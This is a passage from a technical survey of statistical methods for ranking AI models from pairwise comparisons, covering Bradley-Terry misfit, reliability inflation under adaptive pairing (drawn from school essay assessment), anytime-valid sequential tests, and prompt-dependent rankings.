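The factorisation also requires the scheduler to use no information about the coming result beyond what the past record and the pair's scores imply. A scheduler that reads the prompt first can break this condition. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding, and A beats B on 80% of those and 40% of the rest, or 60% overall. If the scheduler sends A and B only coding prompts, the gap between them will be 241 Elo points instead of 70. Discarding some contests after seeing who won would also break the condition.

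The argument shows that, if the model is true and the scheduler uses only past results, the same results give the same estimates under either kind of schedule. It doesn't show how far off the estimates will be in a small sample, and an adaptive schedule can make misleading results more likely. Hamilton and Tawn compare this with a familiar problem in estimating a success rate. If someone tosses a fair coin a fixed number of times, the share of heads will be 50% on average. If they instead stop at the first head, the same calculation gives 69% on average.

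### Adaptive comparative judgement in schools

The best-documented case of this small-sample problem comes from school assessment. In comparative judgement, examiners decide which of two essays is better instead of marking each one, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their decisions into a scale. The essays correspond to the AI systems on a leaderboard. Between 2004 and 2010, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed an adaptive version, which uses earlier decisions to choose the next pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) tells its history from the developers' perspective.

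The algorithm paired pieces of work at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it paired pieces with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that it fitted the model after every round and chose pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where a logit is one unit of $\theta$, or 174 Elo points. The better piece in such a pair should win about two times in three, and the comparison still gives 90% of the maximum information. In the first full trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons among some 350 design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The reported reliability was still 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

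That figure is the scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences. If $S^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores and $\text{MSE}$ is the average of their squared standard errors, then

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2}$$

In the trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 logits and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the formula gives $(9 - 0.45)/9 = 0.95$. The true reliability is the squared correlation between the estimated scores and the true ones. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that this is known only in simulations. Anything that spreads out the estimates without raising their standard errors will raise the SSR, even if the estimates are no more accurate.

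In 2015 Tom Bramley, of the examinations organisation Cambridge Assessment, simulated the adaptive method to check whether this was happening. Adaptive pairing inflated the SSR substantially, and even random data could produce values above 0.8 (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*). *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) also reports Bramley's finding that a true reliability of 0.70 could appear as 0.95.

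### How early luck stretches the scale

This happens because chance results in the first rounds determine later opponents. Suppose an essay of exactly average quality wins three of its first four contests by luck, against opponents with average fitted scores, and then wins eight of its next sixteen. It has 11 wins in 20 contests regardless of whom it faced in the last sixteen, but its score depends on who those opponents were.

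Under random pairing, those opponents are average too. Expected wins must again equal actual wins, so $20\,\sigma(\theta) = 11$, and the essay ends up 35 Elo points above average, with most of the effect of its early luck gone.

Under adaptive pairing, the sixteen opponents are essays with equally high fitted scores, many of them average essays that were also lucky. If their scores equal its own, the condition becomes

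$$4\,\sigma(\theta) + 16 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 11$$

This gives $\sigma(\theta) = 0.75$, a score 191 points above average. If the essay then won half of another hundred contests against opponents with the same fitted score, its score would stay at 191, because the model predicts an even record against equals. Only contests against essays with different scores can correct the mistake, and the algorithm avoids those. Real pairing algorithms are less strict, so the score does get corrected, but slowly.

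Unlucky essays drift down in the same way, so the scale stretches at both ends. Suppose that without adaptive pairing the estimates would have a standard deviation of 1 logit and a typical standard error of 0.55, giving an SSR of 0.70. If adaptive pairing doubles the spread and the standard errors stay the same, the SSR rises to 0.92. The standard errors stay small because the algorithm keeps choosing pairs that look informative at the current estimates.

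### The experiment with examination essays

Alastair Pollitt, who devised the method, objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real data. Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello therefore ran an experiment with real examiners and 150 essays from the GCSE, the exam pupils in England take at 16. The essays, described in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, were diary entries or blogs about changing one's mind and averaged about 500 words.

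Eighteen examiners compared the essays under an adaptive schedule, with 14.4 comparisons per essay. Sixteen other examiners compared the same essays in random pairs, with 13.3 per essay. The adaptive group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which gave a separate scale for those 20 on which adaptive pairing could not have inflated the spread of scores.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, reported an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive study and 0.70 for the random study. The adaptive figure fell to 0.82 when they used the 20 essays to correct for the stretching. In the final analysis, the corrected adaptive figure was 0.84 and the random figure was 0.72. Scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than those from adaptive pairs.

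So most of the apparent advantage was an artefact. The corrected adaptive figure is still higher than the random one, perhaps because matching pairs helped, but the adaptive group also had different examiners and made slightly more comparisons. The correlation with outside marks is no evidence that the adaptive ranking was more valid.

The stretching was large. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 logits in the adaptive study, 1.77 in the random study and 1.52 when Bramley and Vitello pooled all the data. If two essays are one standard deviation apart, the odds that the better one wins are about 105 to 1 on the adaptive scale and less than 5 to 1 on the pooled scale.

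### The developers change the algorithm

The problem also appeared in the developers' own data. Kimbell describes a study in which two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If 0.95 had been the true reliability and both teams had judged the same quality, the correlation should have been close to 0.95.

Rangel-Smith and Lynch, two researchers at the software company that ran the method, then simulated it under different conditions and published a revised design in 2018. They accepted that adaptive pairing inflated the SSR, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They proposed keeping paired pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, instead of 0.67, and not trusting the SSR until after 15 rounds at the smaller distance or 12 at the larger. Bramley told Kimbell that he found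 this sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble when random pairing gives a secure result with a few more rounds.

According to the information formula, a gap of 1.5 logits between two essays gives 60% of the maximum information, and a gap of 2.5 gives 28%. The information from random pairing depends on how widely the essays' true scores are spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considered realistic, a random pair gives 50% of the maximum on average. Pairing at 1.5 logits is then only a little better than pairing at random, and pairing at 2.5 logits is worse. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch associated with expert judges, a random pair gives only 17%, so adaptive pairing saves many comparisons. This fits their finding that an adaptive schedule could reach a given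 true reliability ten rounds sooner when discrimination was high.

The education company RM has since bought the algorithm. Its user guide, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, accepts that the inflation was real but says changes to the algorithm have dealt with it. The guide now suggests planning for about ten comparisons per piece, fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch wanted before anyone relied on the SSR, and extending the session if the SSR has not reached 0.8. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 comparisons to estimate the spread accurately, even with random pairing. Stopping when the SSR passes a threshold is also risky because the SSR is most inflated early on.

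### Correcting the estimates

Another way to deal with the stretching is to keep the adaptive schedule and change how the scores are fitted. Most software already shrinks the scores with a penalty, but Hamilton and Tawn show that the usual penalty does little under adaptive pairing. It moves each essay's win total towards half of its contests by $\epsilon(1 - 2W/m)$, where $W$ is the number of wins, $m$ is the number of contests and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.3. Adaptive pairing already keeps most win totals near half, so the adjustment is small. The lucky essay above won 11 of its 20 contests, so the penalty takes off 0.03 of a win and lowers its score only from 191 to 184.

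They recommend a different penalty, called the α-adjustment. It acts as if every essay had beaten every other essay an extra $\alpha/(n-1)$ times, where $n$ is the number of essays. This adds a little imaginary data on the distant pairs that the schedule avoided. Hamilton and Tawn applied both penalties to the GCSE essay results. The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted scores, in logits.

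| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| Usual penalty ($\epsilon = 0.3$) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment ($\alpha = 0.3$) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The methods roughly agree when they use all the data. With adaptive pairs alone, only the α-adjustment comes close to that common value, and it needs the stronger setting. The same setting shrinks the estimates from the random study too much. The α-adjustment is therefore an imperfect fix, because the right strength depends on how adaptively the pairs were chosen.

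Hamilton and Tawn prefer to estimate the bias by simulation. They fit scores to the original comparisons, simulate assessments that treat those scores as the true ones and follow the same scheduling rule, and then fit scores to each simulation. If the new scores are on average more extreme than the original ones, the difference estimates the bias, and they subtract it from the original scores. In tests with 100 simulated essays and 20 rounds of Swiss pairing, this brought the bias close to zero whichever penalty they started from. The method requires the exact scheduling rule, so they could not use it on the GCSE essays because the details of the scheduling algorithm were unavailable.

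In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove that their Bayesian estimates converge under adaptive pairing if the scheduler sometimes picks a random pair. Sargent and colleagues need the same kind of safeguard. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues also replace the SSR with a reliability measure computed from the posterior distribution, which compares the spread of the scores with their uncertainty. In their simulations, this measure rose with the accuracy of the ranking, which is encouraging, but like the SSR it still measures internal consistency.

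The stretching should be small for established language models. The systems in Daynauth and colleagues' Arena data each had at least 954 contests, compared with about 14 for each GCSE essay. A newly added model has had few contests, like the essays, so its score could be stretched more, particularly if the scheduler matches it with close rivals after a few lucky votes.

### Watching the ranking while votes arrive

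Adaptive evaluation creates another problem, which more votes do not remove. Evaluators check the ranking as results come in and stop when it seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one check at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further check adds another chance of error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results accumulated. Sets of possible ranks with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs.

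A method is anytime-valid if the chance that it ever makes a false statement stays below the chosen level, however often the evaluator checks the results. The usual way to achieve this is with an imaginary bet. To test whether A beats B more than half the time, a gambler starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of the current wealth on A in every contest, at even odds. With a stake of 20%, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If A's true chance of winning is at most one half, the bet is never favourable, so the expected wealth cannot grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20. If the wealth does reach 20, the evaluator can declare A better at the 5% level, no matter how many contests it took.

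The guarantee requires more votes than an ordinary test. If A wins 60 of the first 100 contests, an ordinary one-sided test planned for that point would declare A better, but the gambler's wealth is only 7.5. If A keeps winning at the same rate, the gambler's wealth passes 20 after about 150 contests.

This reasoning still holds under adaptive pairing, because the bet only has to be fair at each contest given what has already happened. The scheduler can use past results however it likes to decide whether A and B meet next. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* uses this approach to rank systems from pairwise votes, in a tournament that chooses the next pair from earlier results. As Khosravi and Huo describe it, the method raises the threshold to account for every ordered pair of systems. With 20 systems there are 380 such pairs, so the wealth must reach 7,600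 rather than 20. At a 60% win rate and the same stake, that takes about 440 contests for one pair. The method then infers further comparisons by transitivity, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, it places A above C. The individual claims do not need the Bradley-Terry model, but this last step does assume that preferences contain no cycles.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a different kind of data, repeated runs of a fixed benchmark in which a model's answers vary. On GSM8K, the ranking of ten models from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases, always among three closely matched models.

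| Method | Data | What may depend on past results | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | Votes on pairs | Choice of pair | Ranks by best-fitting scores, at one planned time and in large samples |
| *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* | Votes on pairs | Choice of pair, time of stopping | Few false ranking claims at any time |
| Khosravi and Huo | All models scored on the same items | Time of stopping, which models to drop | Ranks by mean score, at all times |
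| Gao and colleagues | Repeated runs of one benchmark | Time of stopping | Differences in mean score on that benchmark, at all times |

Each guarantee depends on conditions that cannot be checked from the results alone. Gao and colleagues' guarantee requires independent runs, and they point out that runs with different random seeds may not be independent if they share a cache. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires items that arrive in random order or are drawn independently from one population, so it does not cover an adaptive test such as the one in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, where earlier answers determine the next question.

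## What Bradley-Terry estimates when one score per system does not fit

Many of the guarantees so far assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. When no set of scores can reproduce every pair's win probability, the fitting program still returns a score for every system. With more votes, these scores converge to the best-fitting scores and their intervals narrow as usual.

### The best-fitting scores

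Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all contests that are between $i$ and $j$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that $i$ wins one of them. As votes accumulate, the log-likelihood per contest approaches

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\,\big[\,p_{ij}\ln\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) + (1-p_{ij})\ln\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_i)\,\big]$$

and the best-fitting scores are the ones that maximise it. Statisticians call such a value pseudo-true. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the actual target of the fitting procedure when the model is wrong. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the same balance as in a finite sample, with each system's expected wins equal to its actual wins:

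$$\sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

The bracket for a single pair is largest when the gap between the two scores equals the pair's true log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$. If the model is true, one set of scores achieves this for every pair at once, so the weights $q_{ij}$ make no difference. When the model does not fit, no set of scores can match every pair, and the estimated scores depend on the weights.

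The win probability $p_{ij}$ also depends on the evaluator's choices. If $s_{ij}(x)$ is the chance that a contest between $i$ and $j$ uses item $x$, and $p_{ij}(x)$ is the chance that $i$ wins on that item, then

$$p_{ij} = \sum_x s_{ij}(x)\,p_{ij}(x)$$

Bradley-Terry scores depend partly on how often each pair of systems is compared and on which items. An evaluator can change either one and get different scores for the same systems.

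### How the schedule changes the order

In the cycle from the discussion of adaptive pairing, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry gives the three systems the same score.

Without the contests between C and A, nothing contradicts the other two results, so the fit reproduces them exactly, with A 70 Elo points above B and B 70 points above C. These scores imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, but it actually loses 60% of the time. Leaving out A against B instead gives the order B, C, A, and leaving out B against C gives C, A, B, so any of the three systems can come first depending on which pair is left out.

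Smaller changes to the schedule have smaller effects. In the table, A–B and B–C contests are equally common, and only the frequency of C–A contests changes.

| C–A contests, relative to each other pair | Order | Gap between neighbours (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 70 |
| Half as many | A, B, C | 17 |
| Equally many | All tied | 0 |
| Twice as many | C, B, A | 14 |
| Ten times as many | C, B, A | 30 |

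More data doesn't help. In the first row, with 100 contests on each of the two compared pairs, the standard error of A's lead over B would be 35 points. With 10,000 contests on each, it would fall to 3.5, and the interval around A's 70-point lead would look like very strong evidence that A is better.

Cycles occur when language models act as judges. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, warn that forcing such results into one score per system can distort the ranking. They reword each prompt several times, count the cycles in the results for each wording, and drop the wordings with too many before fitting. The remaining data are more consistent, but if cycles are common on the prompts where systems have different strengths, this selection leaves a narrower set of items than the evaluator started with.

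Misfit can also reverse an order when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A beats both rivals, so the natural order is A, B, C. But with equal numbers of contests, the fit places B 72 points above A, because B's 90% record against C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Without the contests between B and C, A leads B by 7 points. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) warn in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo ratings can fail to produce a consistent order under arbitrary matchmaking, even if the true win probabilities contain no cycles.

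### What happens when different prompts are pooled

Misfit can arise even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true on every prompt. Suppose that on half of all prompts A is 400 points better than B, and B is 400 points better than C, while on the other half the three are equal. Averaged over all prompts, A beats B 70.5% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Each of these rates corresponds to odds of 2.4 to 1. Under the model, the odds of A beating C are the product of the two, or 5.7 to 1. The true odds are only 2.9 to 1, because A has no advantage on half of the prompts.

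If all pairs meet equally often, the best-fitting scores put A 115 points above B and 230 above C. Without the A–C contests, the gaps grow to 151 and 302. The order stays the same here, but the gaps from the two schedules imply different odds for each pair.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) produces a separate set of scores for each prompt, so it has to deal with this whenever it combines them. To build a leaderboard for a chosen mix of prompts, it averages the win probabilities over the mix and then fits a new Bradley-Terry model to the averages, because they no longer follow a simple logistic model. If the prompt-specific scores are right, this gives the same scores as unlimited votes on that mix would. Averaging the scores directly gives a different result. In the example, A would lead B by 200 points, the mean of 400 and 0, instead of the 115 points from the refitted model, and both numbers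 are valid because they are different target quantities.

Pooling can also produce a cycle when no individual prompt has one. Suppose 60% of prompts fall into three equal groups, on which the systems always finish in the order A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B, and the remaining 40% are toss-ups. A beats B on two of the three groups and on half of the toss-ups, so its win rate against B is $0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 60\%$. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate, which gives the cycle above. An evaluator who drew prompts only from the first group would see A win every comparison.

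### The hidden-context theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) generalize this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study reward models, where the comparisons are between answers rather than systems, but the mathematics is the same. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the fitted model, such as who the judge is or which of two instructions the judge was following. On a leaderboard with one score per system, the prompt is also hidden context.

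In the paper's setup, option $a$ has utility $u(a,z)$ in context $z$, and the judge picks the option with the higher utility. The model is fitted without $z$, using only the overall probability $p(a,b)$ that $a$ beats $b$ when $z$ is drawn from its distribution. By the theorem, one option gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which here is the average of $p(a,b)$ over all options $b$. This holds for the reason given earlier for total wins under an equal schedule.

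This result requires unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair, and a distribution of $z$ that is the same whichever pair is being judged. Choosing different items for each pair breaks the last condition. The scores would still follow each system's average win rate in the comparisons that took place, but A's win rate against B and its win rate against C would be measured on different items, so the average would no longer describe performance on any single population of items.

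*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this result for cases where some options appear more often than others. If both members of each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the scores follow a Borda count that gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. This applies to an evaluator who samples new systems more often but pairs them at random, but not to one who matches systems by strength.

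Weighting by opponent makes the ranking sensitive to copies. In the 60% cycle with equal schedules, all three systems tie. If a second copy of C enters, B meets C twice as often and usually beats it, so B moves to first place, 17 points above C and its copy, with A another 17 points below. This effect would not shrink with more votes, unlike the advantage a developer gains from a copy's lucky votes.

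A Borda count may not be what the evaluator wants, because it can favour an answer with lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If they make up 80% of users, the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But omitting it spares most users only a slight inconvenience and greatly harms the others, so average utility is higher when the answer includes it.

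Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Bradley-Terry scores do give that order under some conditions, for instance if the variation caused by this context is independent and has the same distribution for every option (with a mild restriction on its shape). But the scores can come out in a different order even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair.

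The same gap remains when judges are noisy and follow a Bradley-Terry model within each context. Suppose A leads B by 1 logit on 80% of prompts and trails by 5 logits on the rest. On average B is ahead by 0.2 logits, but A wins 59% of the votes overall, with 73% on the first kind of prompt and almost none on the second. Once a system is losing nearly every vote on a prompt, being even worse there barely lowers its overall win rate. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that several votes from the same user on the same task can recover the order by average utility. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the smallest gap in average utility. Leaderboards rarely have such data. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early Arena data set contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than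 three each.

### A ranking that contradicts average performance

Robot evaluation has an objective measure of performance available for comparison. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, construct an example with three robot policies, the programs that control a robot's actions. Each attempt at a task earns a score between 0 and 1 for partial progress. The first and second policies complete the task 30% and 70% of the time, respectively, and otherwise score zero. The third scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability. Their mean scores are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.85.

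On each task, the policy with the higher score wins the comparison, and a coin toss settles ties. The 0.7 policy scores 1 when it succeeds, which beats the steady policy's 0.9, so it wins 70% of their comparisons. It also wins 70% against the 0.3 policy once ties are split, and the steady policy beats the 0.3 policy 70% of the time.

| Policy | Mean score | Average win rate against the other two | Best-fitting score (Elo, equal schedule) |
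|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 70% of the time | 0.70 | 70% | +100 |
| Steady | 0.85 | 50% | 0 |
| Succeeds 30% of the time | 0.30 | 30% | −100 |

The Bradley-Terry fit ranks the 0.7 policy first, and more data only reduces the uncertainty in that ranking. The scores imply that the top policy beats the bottom one 76% of the time instead of 70%, but this misfit does not explain the order. No schedule of comparisons would put the steady policy ahead, and it can at most tie if it is never compared with the 0.7 policy.

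The disagreement arises because a win records only which policy did better, not by how much. The steady policy loses narrowly but wins by a wide margin. Someone who needs a robot to finish the job might well prefer the 0.7 policy, because the steady one never finishes. But if the goal is to measure mean progress, these comparisons cannot recover it, and Badithela and colleagues recommend ranking by progress scores when they are available.

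They found a similar conflict in data from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people judge robot policies in pairs. In a comparison of four policies, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST, although PG-Diff had lower mean progress (0.40 versus 0.46). A sequential test on all the available progress scores supported the opposite order, at an error rate of 10%. This case is less clear than the constructed one because the fit used fewer trials than the test, and human judges may care about things that a progress score leaves out.

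### How large the misfit is in real votes

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight data sets, including chess, tennis, Go and Arena votes on 129 language models. They added terms to the model that could not improve its predictions if Bradley-Terry were true, then checked whether the predictions improved. They rejected Bradley-Terry for all eight data sets. For Arena the p-value was 0.001, which is weaker evidence than in most of the games, even though each language model had about 23,000 contests on average.

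With enough data, a test can reject a model whose errors are too small to matter, so the size of the error is more informative than the rejection. When Tang and colleagues predicted each Arena vote from the earlier ones, Elo, the simplest of three methods, did slightly better than the other two. Its average loss was 0.6607, compared with 0.6611 for a method that gives each system several numbers and can represent cycles, and 0.6619 for the past win rate of each pair. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would score 0.693. In the card game Hearthstone, however, both of the more flexible methods beat Elo.

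Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for misfit among similar models, where choice theory predicts it. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available, which leads to one strength per option and to the Bradley-Terry formula. Gérard Debreu soon objected with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Nearly identical options differ in only a few details, so the better one should win more reliably than their results against unrelated options would suggest. Many language models are near-copies of each other, such as dated versions and different sizes of the same model.

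The study used 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. It labelled every pair of models by how closely they are related, before looking at any votes, and added a multiplier to the model:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

Unrelated models have $k = 1$ by definition. Under Bradley-Terry every other pair would have $k=1$ as well.

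| Relation between the two models | Multiplier, 2024 data | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive contests, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The 2025 multipliers point in the same direction but are less certain, because the 2025 data contain far fewer votes. The main estimates drop ties, and counting them as half-wins reduces the 2024 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

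Correcting for these effects hardly changes the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999. Votes between related models violate the Bradley-Terry model by a measurable amount, but they carry too little weight in the fit to move the scores much because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

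Broad differences in the subject matter of prompts do not explain the effect for related models. When Bakshi and colleagues reweighted each pair's votes to match the prompt mix of unrelated pairs, the multipliers stayed at 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13. Giving every model a separate score for each of 20 topics did not remove the effect either. These checks do not rule out finer differences between prompts.

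### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Reweighting prompts changed little in that study because it compared the multipliers, not the ranks, which can change a lot. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each system's score depends on the type of prompt. Every prompt in the paper's Arena data has one or more of ten tags, such as code, mathematics or creative writing. A system's score is a baseline plus an adjustment for each tag the prompt has. The table gives estimated ranks among ten systems for prompts with a single tag, with 95% intervals.

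| System | Code | Math | Real world | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 1 (1–4) | 3 (2–9) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 2 (1–6) | 10 (6–10) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 9 (4–10) | 1 (1–1) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 7 (4–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Most of the intervals are wide, and many of the apparent differences could be chance, but some are not. Qwen-Max ranks in the top four on code but in the bottom five on prompts tagged for specificity. The contrast is sharper when tags are combined. On a mix of tags meant to represent complex coding, Grok-4 ranks last and Qwen-Max second. On a creative mix, Grok-4 ranks first and Qwen-Max ninth (interval 4 to 10). Both of Grok-4's intervals contain only one rank.

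These extremes depend partly on the model's assumption that the effects of tags add together. Grok-4 ranks fifth on code alone and falls to last only after the model adjusts for several other tags. If the effects don't simply add, the estimate for the mix could be wrong even though its interval is narrow.

A single leaderboard averages over all of this, so its ranking depends on the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, A beats B on 80% of coding prompts and 40% of all others. If the share of coding prompts is $c$, A's overall win rate is $0.4 + 0.4c$, so A ranks first only when more than a quarter of the prompts are about coding. A led by 70 points when half of the prompts were about coding, but B leads by 42 when only 10% are. The systems are the same in both cases, and because there are only two, a Bradley-Terry model fits both sets of votes perfectly.

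In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) define scores that do not depend on how often each pair of systems was sampled. They start from the probability that each system beats each other system on a given prompt, use a fixed formula to turn those probabilities into scores, and average the scores over a stated population of prompts. The formula can be a Borda count, a version of Rank Centrality, or a projection that gives the Bradley-Terry scores whenever that model is true. Changing the sampling schedule affects the precision of the estimates but not the quantities being estimated. The method corrects for the sampling by weighting or prediction, so every pair must have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt.

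### When selection concentrates on the misfit

The misfit has little effect on Arena's order because Arena samples matchups broadly, but under a different schedule it could change the ranking. Suppose contests with unrelated models place a new version 50 points above its predecessor and a rival from another lab 60 points above that predecessor. The rival should rank 10 points above the new version. If the new version meets only its predecessor, however, the multiplier of 1.37 increases its lead over the predecessor to about 69 points, placing it about 9 points above the rival.

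Direct votes between the two versions are still the best evidence on whether the new one beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 of these votes were enough to estimate the new version's win rate against the old one to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected. Direct votes mislead only if the evaluator uses them to rank the new version against other systems.

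Item selection can have a much larger effect, because a rule that searches a large pool can make a rare kind of item common in the test. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time on 95% of items, but only 10% of the time on the remaining 5%. On random items, A wins 52.75% of the time and leads by 19 points. Without the unusual items it would lead by 35, so they reduce its lead by 16 points without changing the ranking. If the selection rule picks enough of them to fill half the test, A's win rate falls to 32.5% and it trails B by 127 points.

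## Choosing the items on which systems disagree

Feng et al. and Luo et al. use maximum-discrepancy selection, which is a search of this kind. It began in vision science as a way to compare formulas that predict what people see.

### From synthetic images to language models

Researchers usually compare two such formulas by collecting human ratings of sample images and checking which formula predicts the ratings better. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, objected that no sample of practical size covers the possible images. Testing just one image for each combination of dark and bright pixels would take $2^N$ images for $N$ pixels, and even a small picture has thousands of pixels.

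They had a computer construct the test images instead. One example compares two formulas for the contrast between a bright square and its darker background. The first formula takes the difference in brightness, and the second divides that difference by the brightness of the background. A square of brightness 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on 90 have equal contrast by the first formula (10 in both cases) but not by the second (1.0 and 0.11). If viewers see a clear difference in contrast, the first formula is wrong about this pair. The second formula is tested with a square of 20 on 10 and one of 100 on 50, which have equal contrast by that formula (1.0 in both cases) but not by the first (10 and 50). The better formula is the one whose supposedly equal pairs are harder for viewers to tell apart.

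The main experiment compared two measures of image quality, mean squared error and the structural similarity index. The program started from ten photographs, each at ten levels of noise. For each of these 100 starting images, it built a pair that one measure scored the same and the other scored as differently as possible, then built a second pair with the roles swapped, giving 200 pairs. Five viewers chose the better image in each pair. At medium and high noise, they could tell the images apart much more reliably when the squared error was equal than when the structural similarity was equal, so structural similarity did better. Wang and Simoncelli wrote that the method can't prove a model correct and should complement the ordinary test. They also warned that both models might fail, leaving no winner, and that the constructed images may look highly unnatural.

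*Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* (Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the construction of images with a search through existing ones, which made the method practical for more than two models. Each model takes a turn as the defender while the others attack it. The program sorts the pool into six quality levels by the defender's scores. For each attacker, it then picks the two images in each level that the attacker scores furthest apart and the defender scores about the same. With 16 models, this gave 1,440 pairs from a pool of almost 100,000 images, and 31 people said which image in each pair looked better and by how much. A model's aggressiveness measures how clearly people confirm the differences it found as an attacker, and its resistance measures how little difference they see in the pairs selected when it was the defender.

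A single image is enough to compare two image classifiers, which output a label such as "chihuahua" instead of a number. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how much two classifiers disagreed by the distance between their labels in WordNet, a hierarchy of English words in which "chihuahua" is further from "watermelon" than from another breed of dog. For each pair of classifiers, they searched 168,000 photographs for the 30 on which the labels were furthest apart. They kept only images on which both classifiers were at least 80% confident, and limited how many could share a predicted label.

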